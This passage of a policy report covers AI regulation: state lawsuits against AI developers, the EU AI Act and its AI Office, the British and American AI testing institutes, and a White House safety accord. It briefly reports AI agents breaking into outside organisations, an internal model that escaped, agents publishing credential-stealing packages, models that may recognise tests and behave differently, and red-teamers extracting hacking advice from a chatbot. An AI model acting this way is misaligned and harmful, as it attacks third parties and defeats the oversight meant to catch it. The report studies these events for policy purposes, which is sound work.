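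Attorneys general are using the same approach against AI developers. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in 2026 and called the case the first of its kind by a state, according to Mondaq's *AI Reporter* (2026). On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. By coordinating, the states can share research and make OpenAI defend itself in eight courts at once.

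States can also hire private lawyers on a contingency fee, which means that the law firm pays the costs of the case and takes a share of the winnings. Suppose a case would cost $30 million to fight and has a 40% chance of producing $500 million. A firm entitled to 20% of the winnings can expect

0.40 × 0.20 × $500 million = $40 million,

so it may take the case even if the legislature would never have approved $30 million for it. States used such firms against tobacco companies in the 1990s and won a settlement worth an estimated $206 billion over 25 years. Texas also hired private firms for its facial recognition case against Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

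Contingency fees largely close the gap in resources when a lot of money is at stake. They don't help a state defend a law against NetChoice, because the state wins no money if it succeeds. They also work poorly when the state mainly wants a company to change its practices. Critics worry that private lawyers will settle for cash when the public needs a court order, or donate to the campaigns of attorneys general who might hire them. Courts have generally allowed these arrangements if government lawyers keep control of the case.

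### Do lawsuits lead to narrower laws?

Colorado is the most prominent example of a state that narrowed an AI law after a company sued. Davis Wright Tremaine lists xAI's lawsuit and industry pressure among the reasons for the change. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new version removes many provisions xAI challenged.

But efforts to weaken the law began long before the suit. Polis had called for changes when he signed the original in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it. A group of technology companies, business associations, unions and progressive organisations began negotiating the replacement in late 2025, according to ArcaMax. The bill's main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said that "everybody lost and everybody won", Axios reported in *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). The lawsuit may have made the deal more urgent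 but probably didn't determine most of its terms.

NetChoice sued over Utah's social media laws in December 2023, and legislators repealed and replaced them a few months later. A judge still blocked part of the replacement. Arkansas also rewrote its age-check law after losing in court, but NetChoice dismissed the changes as "cosmetic" and a judge blocked the new version.

Neither state gave up, and others have kept passing similar laws. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes a pattern of states enacting more of these laws and then delaying them. The threat of a suit seems to affect the wording and timing of popular child safety laws more than whether states pass them. It may have a stronger effect on AI laws with less public support.

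A narrower law is not necessarily worse, since the First Amendment often requires a state to restrict less speech. It would be more worrying if legislators removed lawful provisions just to avoid the cost of defending them. Internal legal advice could be evidence of this, particularly if the state's own lawyers expected to win.

### The constitutional reply

NetChoice's defenders say that courts block these laws because they violate the constitution, regardless of who pays the lawyers. In Virginia, the judge accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in protecting children but held that the First Amendment limited how it could do so, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia’s social media time‑limit law for minors blocked* (2026). Less wealthy plaintiffs have also won. In 2025, a Texas student group backed by a civil liberties organisation obtained an injunction against parts of HB 18, which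 NetChoice had also challenged. The defeats of NetChoice in Georgia and xAI in Minnesota also show that well-funded plaintiffs can lose when their cases are badly prepared.

Money affects which state laws judges get to consider, because someone has to pay for each challenge. Companies choose to challenge laws that threaten their own businesses, and a win in one state can then help them challenge a similar law in another. In November 2025, NetChoice persuaded a judge to block Colorado's social media warnings by arguing that the government cannot make private speakers adopt its position, according to *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (The Center Square, 2025). A year later it made much the same argument against New York's warning labels, according to *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026). The Colorado ruling doesn't bind a New York judge, but NetChoice could reuse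 the arguments it had already written.

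## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

Unlike the US Congress, the European Union has passed a binding law on frontier AI. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models sold in any of the 27 member countries. Large American companies lobbied to keep such duties off developers, and France and Germany tried to make the duties voluntary. The duties remained binding, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, and it began with a few dozen specialists.

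### Lobbying over the law in 2022 and 2023

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated AI systems by their use. A tool for screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk and needed testing, documentation and human oversight. This approach did not suit a model like GPT-3, which customers could use for almost anything. National governments began to discuss general-purpose AI in 2022, and ChatGPT's release that November made the question urgent. The negotiations became "highly polarized", according to appliedAI's *EU AI Act* (2024).

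American companies mostly argued that the duties should fall on whoever put a model to a risky use, and Google and Microsoft made this case in Brussels. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, but took this back within days. The companies got part of what they wanted, since the final Act does not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk. Their argument had some merit because a developer cannot foresee every use, but a firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot check how the developer trained it.

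Two European startups had more success with governments. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, had Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, as an adviser and shareholder. Large German companies backed Aleph Alpha, a German developer. Both startups warned that heavy obligations on models would stop Europe from catching up with the United States. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first, and the talks on the AI Act nearly collapsed.

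O's move from ministry to startup is a clear example of the revolving door. But Mistral was only a few months old and could not have outspent Google or Microsoft. It had influence because it might become a French company able to compete with OpenAI, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted one regardless of its lobbying. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which weakened the argument that looser rules would protect Europe's independence.

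The European Parliament refused to rely on voluntary codes. On 8 December 2023, negotiators agreed to binding duties in a deal that also gave the AI Office its role, according to the European Commission's *Next steps for the AI Office* (2024). France dropped its objections in February 2024.

### Duties for developers and the code of practice

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's guidelines generally apply these duties to models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

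Models with "systemic risk" face stricter rules. Their developers must test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Unlike those states' laws, the Act has no revenue test, so a company with few sales can face all of these duties.

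A code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts wrote it after consulting about a thousand participants, including the developers, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code resembles what France and Germany had asked for, except that the Commission can fine a company for breaching those duties.

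By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to ask other companies for more information.

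The companies had to comply with the Act anyway, and the code was probably the easiest way to do it, so the long list of signatories doesn't prove that they welcomed the law. Still, the code's safety chapter normally requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, a requirement that California's legislators had removed from SB 53.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Until then, the AI Office could ask developers for help but could not require it. The office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

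| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Request information | Demand technical documentation, training data summaries and safety reports |
| Evaluate a model | Test it directly or through outside experts, with access to source code if necessary |
| Require measures | Tell the developer to comply or reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Impose a fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

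The 3% limit on fines exceeds the €15 million limit once a company's turnover passes €500 million. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and Christoph calculates that it would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access, but Article 101 of the Act as adopted in 2024 applies the 3% limit to those failures too. This matters because a lower maximum would let a company with something serious to hide save money by refusing to answer.

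If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also settle the case by making the company's promises binding. Settlements save time, but they require officials who can tell whether the promised safeguards would work.

A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts. If the Commission demands provisional payment or a bank guarantee during the appeal, as it does in competition cases, appealing will benefit AI developers much less than it has benefited technology companies in Ireland.

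### The first requests for information

The AI Office took on its new powers within weeks of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. By then it had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and secure channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can also interview companies' staff during investigations, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026).

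The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how these developers stopped people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These companies had not published their training data summaries or had ignored the Commission's informal questions.

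In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of binding requests and said that several Chinese companies had also received them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Anthropic had admitted in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. The EU AI Office wrote to both American companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

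In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also threatened stronger action, saying the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By early December the Commission had apparently not fined anyone or removed a model under these rules. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and, if those fail, use its formal powers.

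### Does the Act cover an escaped model?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, although California's law did not require it to tell the state. It is unclear whether the AI Act obliged OpenAI to report, so this may not show that the European rules work better. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, attributes the uncertainty to the Act's definition of a "serious incident". Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added the rules for general-purpose models. It covers death or serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects, so the attack might not count.

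The Commission has tried to close this gap by interpreting the rules. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, as does the code of practice that OpenAI signed, but neither text binds a court.

The Act may also not cover the main model in the attack. It applies to models on the EU market, and this was an internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The institute argues that the report had to cover it anyway because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. If only internal models had been involved, a developer could more easily have argued that it had nothing to report.

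In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report it. The AI Office could clarify its guidelines without new legislation, but if a company challenged its interpretation, the EU courts would decide. This weakness comes from how the law was drafted, and hiring more engineers would not fix it.

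Members of the European Parliament did not hear about the Hugging Face attack through official channels. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". A report to the AI Office, the regulator, doesn't necessarily reach the politicians who could change the law.

### Staff and pay

Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission expected to need about 100 people for the AI Office, 20 of them transferred from other departments, but had not set aside extra money for them in its long-term budget. The office has since grown past that number, but only part of it enforces the Act. Other units promote AI research, the use of AI in health care, and international cooperation.

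| Date | Whole AI Office | Staff closest to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 working on the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No separate figure |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the AI Safety unit |
| July 2026 | No new figure | 71 in the safety and compliance units together |
| 2027 (planned) | No figure | About 40 more in those two units |

The 2024 figures come from Voss's *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). The first 2026 figures come from Virkkunen's reply to a member of Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds. The Next Web put that unit at 36 people in July, so the two sources may have counted differently. The combined figure of 71 and the plan for 2027 come from Politis' *EU Begins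 Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

Transformer found that the office was advertising salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. EU staff pay little tax, so this is good pay compared with universities or most national governments, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over a million dollars a year. Some experts took other jobs while waiting months for the Commission to decide on their applications. In autumn 2025, the safety unit had no permanent head, and the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty, although applications had closed the previous December. By August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser.

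The AI Office has nonetheless attracted some strong candidates. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds in 2024. Simon Möller came from Google, Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AISI. At least two employees left for AISI in 2025.

Pay is not the only obstacle to hiring experts. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) restricts the 40 planned posts to EU citizens, offers initial contracts of one year and says that the jobs depend on future budgets. A specialist with a secure job may not want to move to Brussels on those terms. The EU sets these conditions itself, and it could admit foreign specialists, offer longer contracts or raise salaries for a few dozen people at little cost compared with its total budget. The companies' wealth makes experts expensive, but it does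 not explain why the Commission hires them so slowly.

Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. According to Christoph, it recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a conservative German member of Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units. Both numbers depend on how many models the office should examine each year and how much testing it should do itself, so they are informed judgements rather than measured requirements. If Pour Demain's figure refers to roughly the same two units, the gap is

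160 − (71 + 40) = 49 people,

even if the Commission fills every planned post in 2027 and nobody leaves.

The AI Office will also take on more tasks. It planned to hire 53 people for work including central enforcement and a programme for testing new AI products under supervision, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, so not all of them will be available to examine frontier models.

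### What the AI Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would amend the Act. Parliament and the national governments reached a political agreement on it on 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
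| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines. Large companies benefit because they will deal with one regulator instead of many, but they cannot choose a country with a lenient regulator, as they arguably could under the GDPR.

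### Who wanted the delay?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, openly called for a two-year pause on the main parts of the AI Act. The Commission said there would be no pause. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in an influential 2024 report that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In September 2025 he called for a delay to the Act's high-risk rules. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked for a one-year delay that November, the day before the Commission published its proposal to change the Act.

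American companies wanted lighter rules too. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. The total covers lobbying on every digital subject, not just AI, and includes European firms.

The US government also applied pressure. Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's approach to AI in February 2025, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A few days after the Commission published the Omnibus proposal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went to Brussels and linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in EU digital rules. His visit came too late to have caused the proposal, but the earlier threats might have influenced it.

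The Omnibus fits European worries about competitiveness better than it fits American pressure. It kept the enforcement date for the rules on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers. The rules it postponed affect European manufacturers, banks and employers as well as American software companies. If Washington or the frontier developers had dictated the changes, the model rules would probably have been the first to be relaxed. The developers may have had more influence on a companion proposal that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

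The EU was also not ready to enforce the rules. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply with the high-risk rules were late. Every member country was supposed to name its enforcement authorities by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. In Poland, budget pressure led the government to plan to place its new regulator's support staff within a ministry, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. Enforcing detailed rules without standards or regulators would have been unfair, especially to small companies. But the missed deadlines also gave opponents of the law a respectable reason to ask for more time.

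### A strict law with a small staff

The Act is strong evidence that rich technology companies cannot always stop a law. They and the governments of the EU's two largest economies failed to prevent binding duties. Most leading developers then signed a code that is stricter in some ways than American state laws.

The Act mostly regulates companies from outside Europe, as The Next Web points out, so EU legislators risked fewer local jobs and less tax revenue than legislators in California do. When Mistral and Aleph Alpha seemed to be at risk, their governments tried to make the duties voluntary. When European manufacturers complained about the high-risk rules, the EU postponed them. European politicians seem to have responded more to possible harm to their own industry than to the size of American lobbying budgets.

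The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after it gained the power to do so, and it pressed OpenAI and Anthropic when their disclosures fell short. It is therefore too early to conclude that the office's small staff makes the law ineffective. Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* quotes a warning that enforcers need "some real experts, in order to understand what companies are telling them". A few people can collect documents, but checking their accuracy requires engineers with access to the model, and the office has yet to show publicly that it can do this against a developer's wishes.

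Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests roughly how long a contested case might take. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, within months of gaining its powers over the largest platforms, and fined the company €120 million two years later. Christoph notes that the team enforcing that law had more staff and years of experience in competition cases. At the same pace, an AI case opened at the end of 2026 would lead to a fine at the end of 2028. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

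A recall could work faster than a fine and cost a developer much more, since the developer would immediately lose its European customers. The recall would also anger those customers and probably the US government. McNeil notes that recent European penalties on American companies have irritated Trump. If the AI Office finds a dangerous model and the Commission hesitates to act, fear of American tariffs may explain the hesitation better than a lack of engineers.

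## Government AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States

The EU's AI Office has wide legal powers over frontier developers but is short of specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before release, but it cannot order a company to do anything. The American testing centre, CAISI, also lacks this power and has far less money than AISI. Both institutes compete with the same companies for the same kind of specialists, so comparing them helps to show how much the shortage of specialists holds a government back and how much depends on its own choices.

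### The market for AI specialists

According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 71% of people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 took jobs in industry, up from 41% in 2011. Another 20% stayed in universities, and less than a tenth went into government or did something else.

Pay is an obvious reason. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. OpenAI's average stock award alone was more than seven times that maximum, which is about $196,000 at $1.35 to the pound.

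Companies also own about 80% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, up from 40% in 2019, according to a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. A researcher who wants to train a frontier model therefore has little choice but to work for a developer. Testing institutes are less affected, because testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

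Some specialists accept the lower pay. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate, chose AISI over a job in San Francisco and leads its red team, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The New York Times reported that many of his colleagues had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". The work is unusual because AISI's researchers can study unreleased models from several competing companies and report their results directly to ministers.

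### How Britain recruited its testers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced Britain's AI testing institute at an international summit in November 2023. Earlier that year he had met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who told him that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. The three therefore helped persuade Britain to set up the institute, which now tests their companies' models.

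Ordinary civil service pay would not have attracted many of the people AISI wanted, so the government added an allowance outside the normal pay scale for digital and data jobs. An older AISI job advertisement, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, lists a top package of £145,000, more than half of which is a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230 on top of a base salary of £68,770. AISI also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, which would add about £20,000 a year.

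Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page. The EU's AI Office restricts its new posts to EU citizens, and CAISI hires only Americans. Security rules limit the British advantage, however. Some AISI posts need a clearance that normally requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten.

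Several leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) came from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to run OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. In mid-2026 AISI said its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI also has trouble keeping senior people, and its careers page now describes Irving as a former chief scientist.

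### Testing models that can hack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, while the EU's AI Office was still struggling to get access.

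One of AISI's tests that spring simulated an attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. The test shows that the models could link many steps into one long attack. It does not show that they could break into every company's network, because a simulation may lack the alarms and human defenders of a real one.

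Security experts widely cited AISI's findings on Mythos. Anthropic limited the model to a small group of partners, mostly large technology companies and banks, and by June had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had decided to restrict Mythos before AISI published anything, so the evaluation did not compel that decision. The evaluation was probably more useful to banks and other governments, which could check Anthropic's alarming claims about its own product against results from a body with no product to sell.

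AISI also tests whether a company's safeguards work. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team shares such results with the developer, which tries to fix the problem and then reports back. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

### Access on the companies' terms

AISI has no regulatory power, so it gets unreleased models only if the developers agree to provide them. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had still not let AISI test models before release, although they had accepted the idea at the summit five months earlier.

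AISI now says that its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both statements could be true, since a company can explain its safety methods without disclosing its training data. But testers who see only the finished model may miss a weakness that the training records would reveal. AISI is also studying whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, which would make test results look better than they should.

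By cooperating, developers get free testing by experts, warning of problems before customers find them, and some public credit. In return, AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Some secrecy is sensible because a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether AISI ever softens a finding to protect its relationship with a developer. AISI has no legal power to demand access, so a company that resented a report could withhold its next model.

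Sunak told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". They still decide which models to submit and what to do about the results. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. Britain had managed to hire experts for AISI, but in spring 2026 the institute still had no law to apply and no enforcement powers.

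### The American institute since 2025

Under President Joe Biden, the United States created a similar body, the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it.

The institute lost staff soon after President Donald Trump returned to office. In February 2025 NIST's probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires, expected to lose their jobs imminently. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the cuts would gut the institute, which was new and had many such employees. By June the administration planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which NIST (2025) describes as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. CyberScoop reports that NIST as a whole has shed more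 than 700 positions since Trump took office, though that number does not show how many people left CAISI.

CAISI then went through three heads in four months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. The administration forced him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had only just realised he had worked there. The department said it decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the formalities, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). That doesn't explain why the department changed its mind, and the administration was by then in an open dispute with Anthropic, so the press accounts seem more likely.

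Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

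CAISI also stopped publishing its evaluations. It had released reports, most recently in May 2026, warning American companies about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June, the press reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it publish again where possible, arguing that open results help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

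The halt came shortly after an executive order of 2 June, which made much of the work secret. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Developers submit their models voluntarily (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Officials finished the rules for these reviews by 1 August, but the White House would not say whether it would publish them, according to Semafor. A company not invited to a private briefing would therefore have had to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

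Security is a reasonable argument for classifying some of these results, since they could help an attacker choose which model to steal or misuse. But AISI tests for the same dangers and still publishes part of its work. A complete halt to publication prevents legislators and the public from judging whether CAISI does its job well.

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Officially,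 CAISSI still reports to the director of NIST.

Critics fear that White House officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass a favoured company, or exaggerate the faults of a company they dislike. Others think that closeness to the president could give CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. Nobody has publicly shown that the White House changed a result, but with publication halted, outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

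### Scarce talent or political choice?

A fair comparison of the two budgets has to use the same period. The New York Times says that £360 million of government money backs AISI, without saying over how many years. AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. At that rate £360 million would last about five and a half years, so the larger figure is presumably a total for several years. CAISSI's $10 million is for a single year. On an annual basis the comparison is

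£66 million × 1.35 ≈ $89 million, against $10 million,

or about nine to one. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News makes it about eight to one, perhaps because it used a different exchange rate or year. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, which makes the gap look even stranger.

NIST also has $45 million for AI outside CAISI in 2026, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026), from a company that helps applicants find grants. Even if all of it went on testing advanced models, which is unlikely, the American total would be less than two-thirds of AISI's budget.

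| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66 million (about $89 million) | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Six small teams |
| Advertised technical pay | Up to £145,000 (about $196,000) | $120,579 to $195,200 for a research scientist |
| Nationality | Almost any for technical posts | US citizens only |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
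| Power to compel a developer | None | None |
| Published evaluations | Some | Halted in 2026 |
| Leadership | Interim director in mid-2026 | Acting director since July 2026 |

The two institutes offer almost the same top pay for technical work. CAISI's figures come from a single vacancy notice, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* (December 2025), and other posts may pay differently. A salary of $195,200 is also less attractive in San Francisco, where CAISI has an office and AI developers make their highest offers. Still, low salaries alone cannot explain why Britain recruited so many more specialists.

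The US government also has flexible hiring rules. Another NIST vacancy notice allowed CAISI to hire directly, without the usual ranking of applicants, because of a "severe shortage of candidates". That phrase supports the scarcity explanation. But by 30 September 2026 none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, while AISI was advertising for scientists that month. If a shortage of candidates were the main problem, one would expect CAISI to have open posts it could not fill.

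Higher pay would solve much of the problem. If the United States hired 100 specialists at $1 million a year each, five times the current maximum, the bill would be $100 million, or about 5% of the $1.85 billion that Almeida gives as NIST's 2026 budget. Some people would still prefer building models to testing them, and Congress would dislike paying engineers more than the president. But a government that considered the risk urgent could afford it.

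The developers are also hard to blame for CAISI's weakness. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June executive order. They may have hoped that voluntary testing by a respected institute would reduce the demand for binding rules. A weak institute's approval would do little to reduce that demand because it has little credibility.

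The administration's disorder explains part of the decline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash in June between Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, over who should handle dangerous models, and the departure of several advisers who understood the technology. Yet the government could act quickly when it wanted to. That same month Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed export controls on Anthropic, a frontier developer, which led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models. The government's main civilian testing centre, meanwhile, lacked a stable director.

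The United States may have lost less expertise than CAISSI's decline suggests, because the NSA may have taken over the most important tests. The NSA employs many security specialists, and a classified budget could be far larger than $10 million. But the June order's request to the NSA and its partners covers hacking ability, not biological weapons or the other risks that CAISSI studies. Secret results are also of little use to the state regulators and members of Congress who have to decide what developers should do.

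On balance, politics explains more of the gap than scarce talent does. The shortage makes every government institute, including AISI, smaller and less stable than it should be, but it doesn't explain why the United States, which has most of the world's AI specialists, gave its institute a ninth of the British budget, removed a qualified director within days and stopped hiring.

### The White House accord

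After AI models repeatedly broke into outside systems, Trump invited the companies' leaders to lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026. He and six of them signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Musk signed for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. The sixth was Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

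Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of controls that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
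3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord includes outside audits, which California's SB 53 does not require. It is voluntary and creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding".

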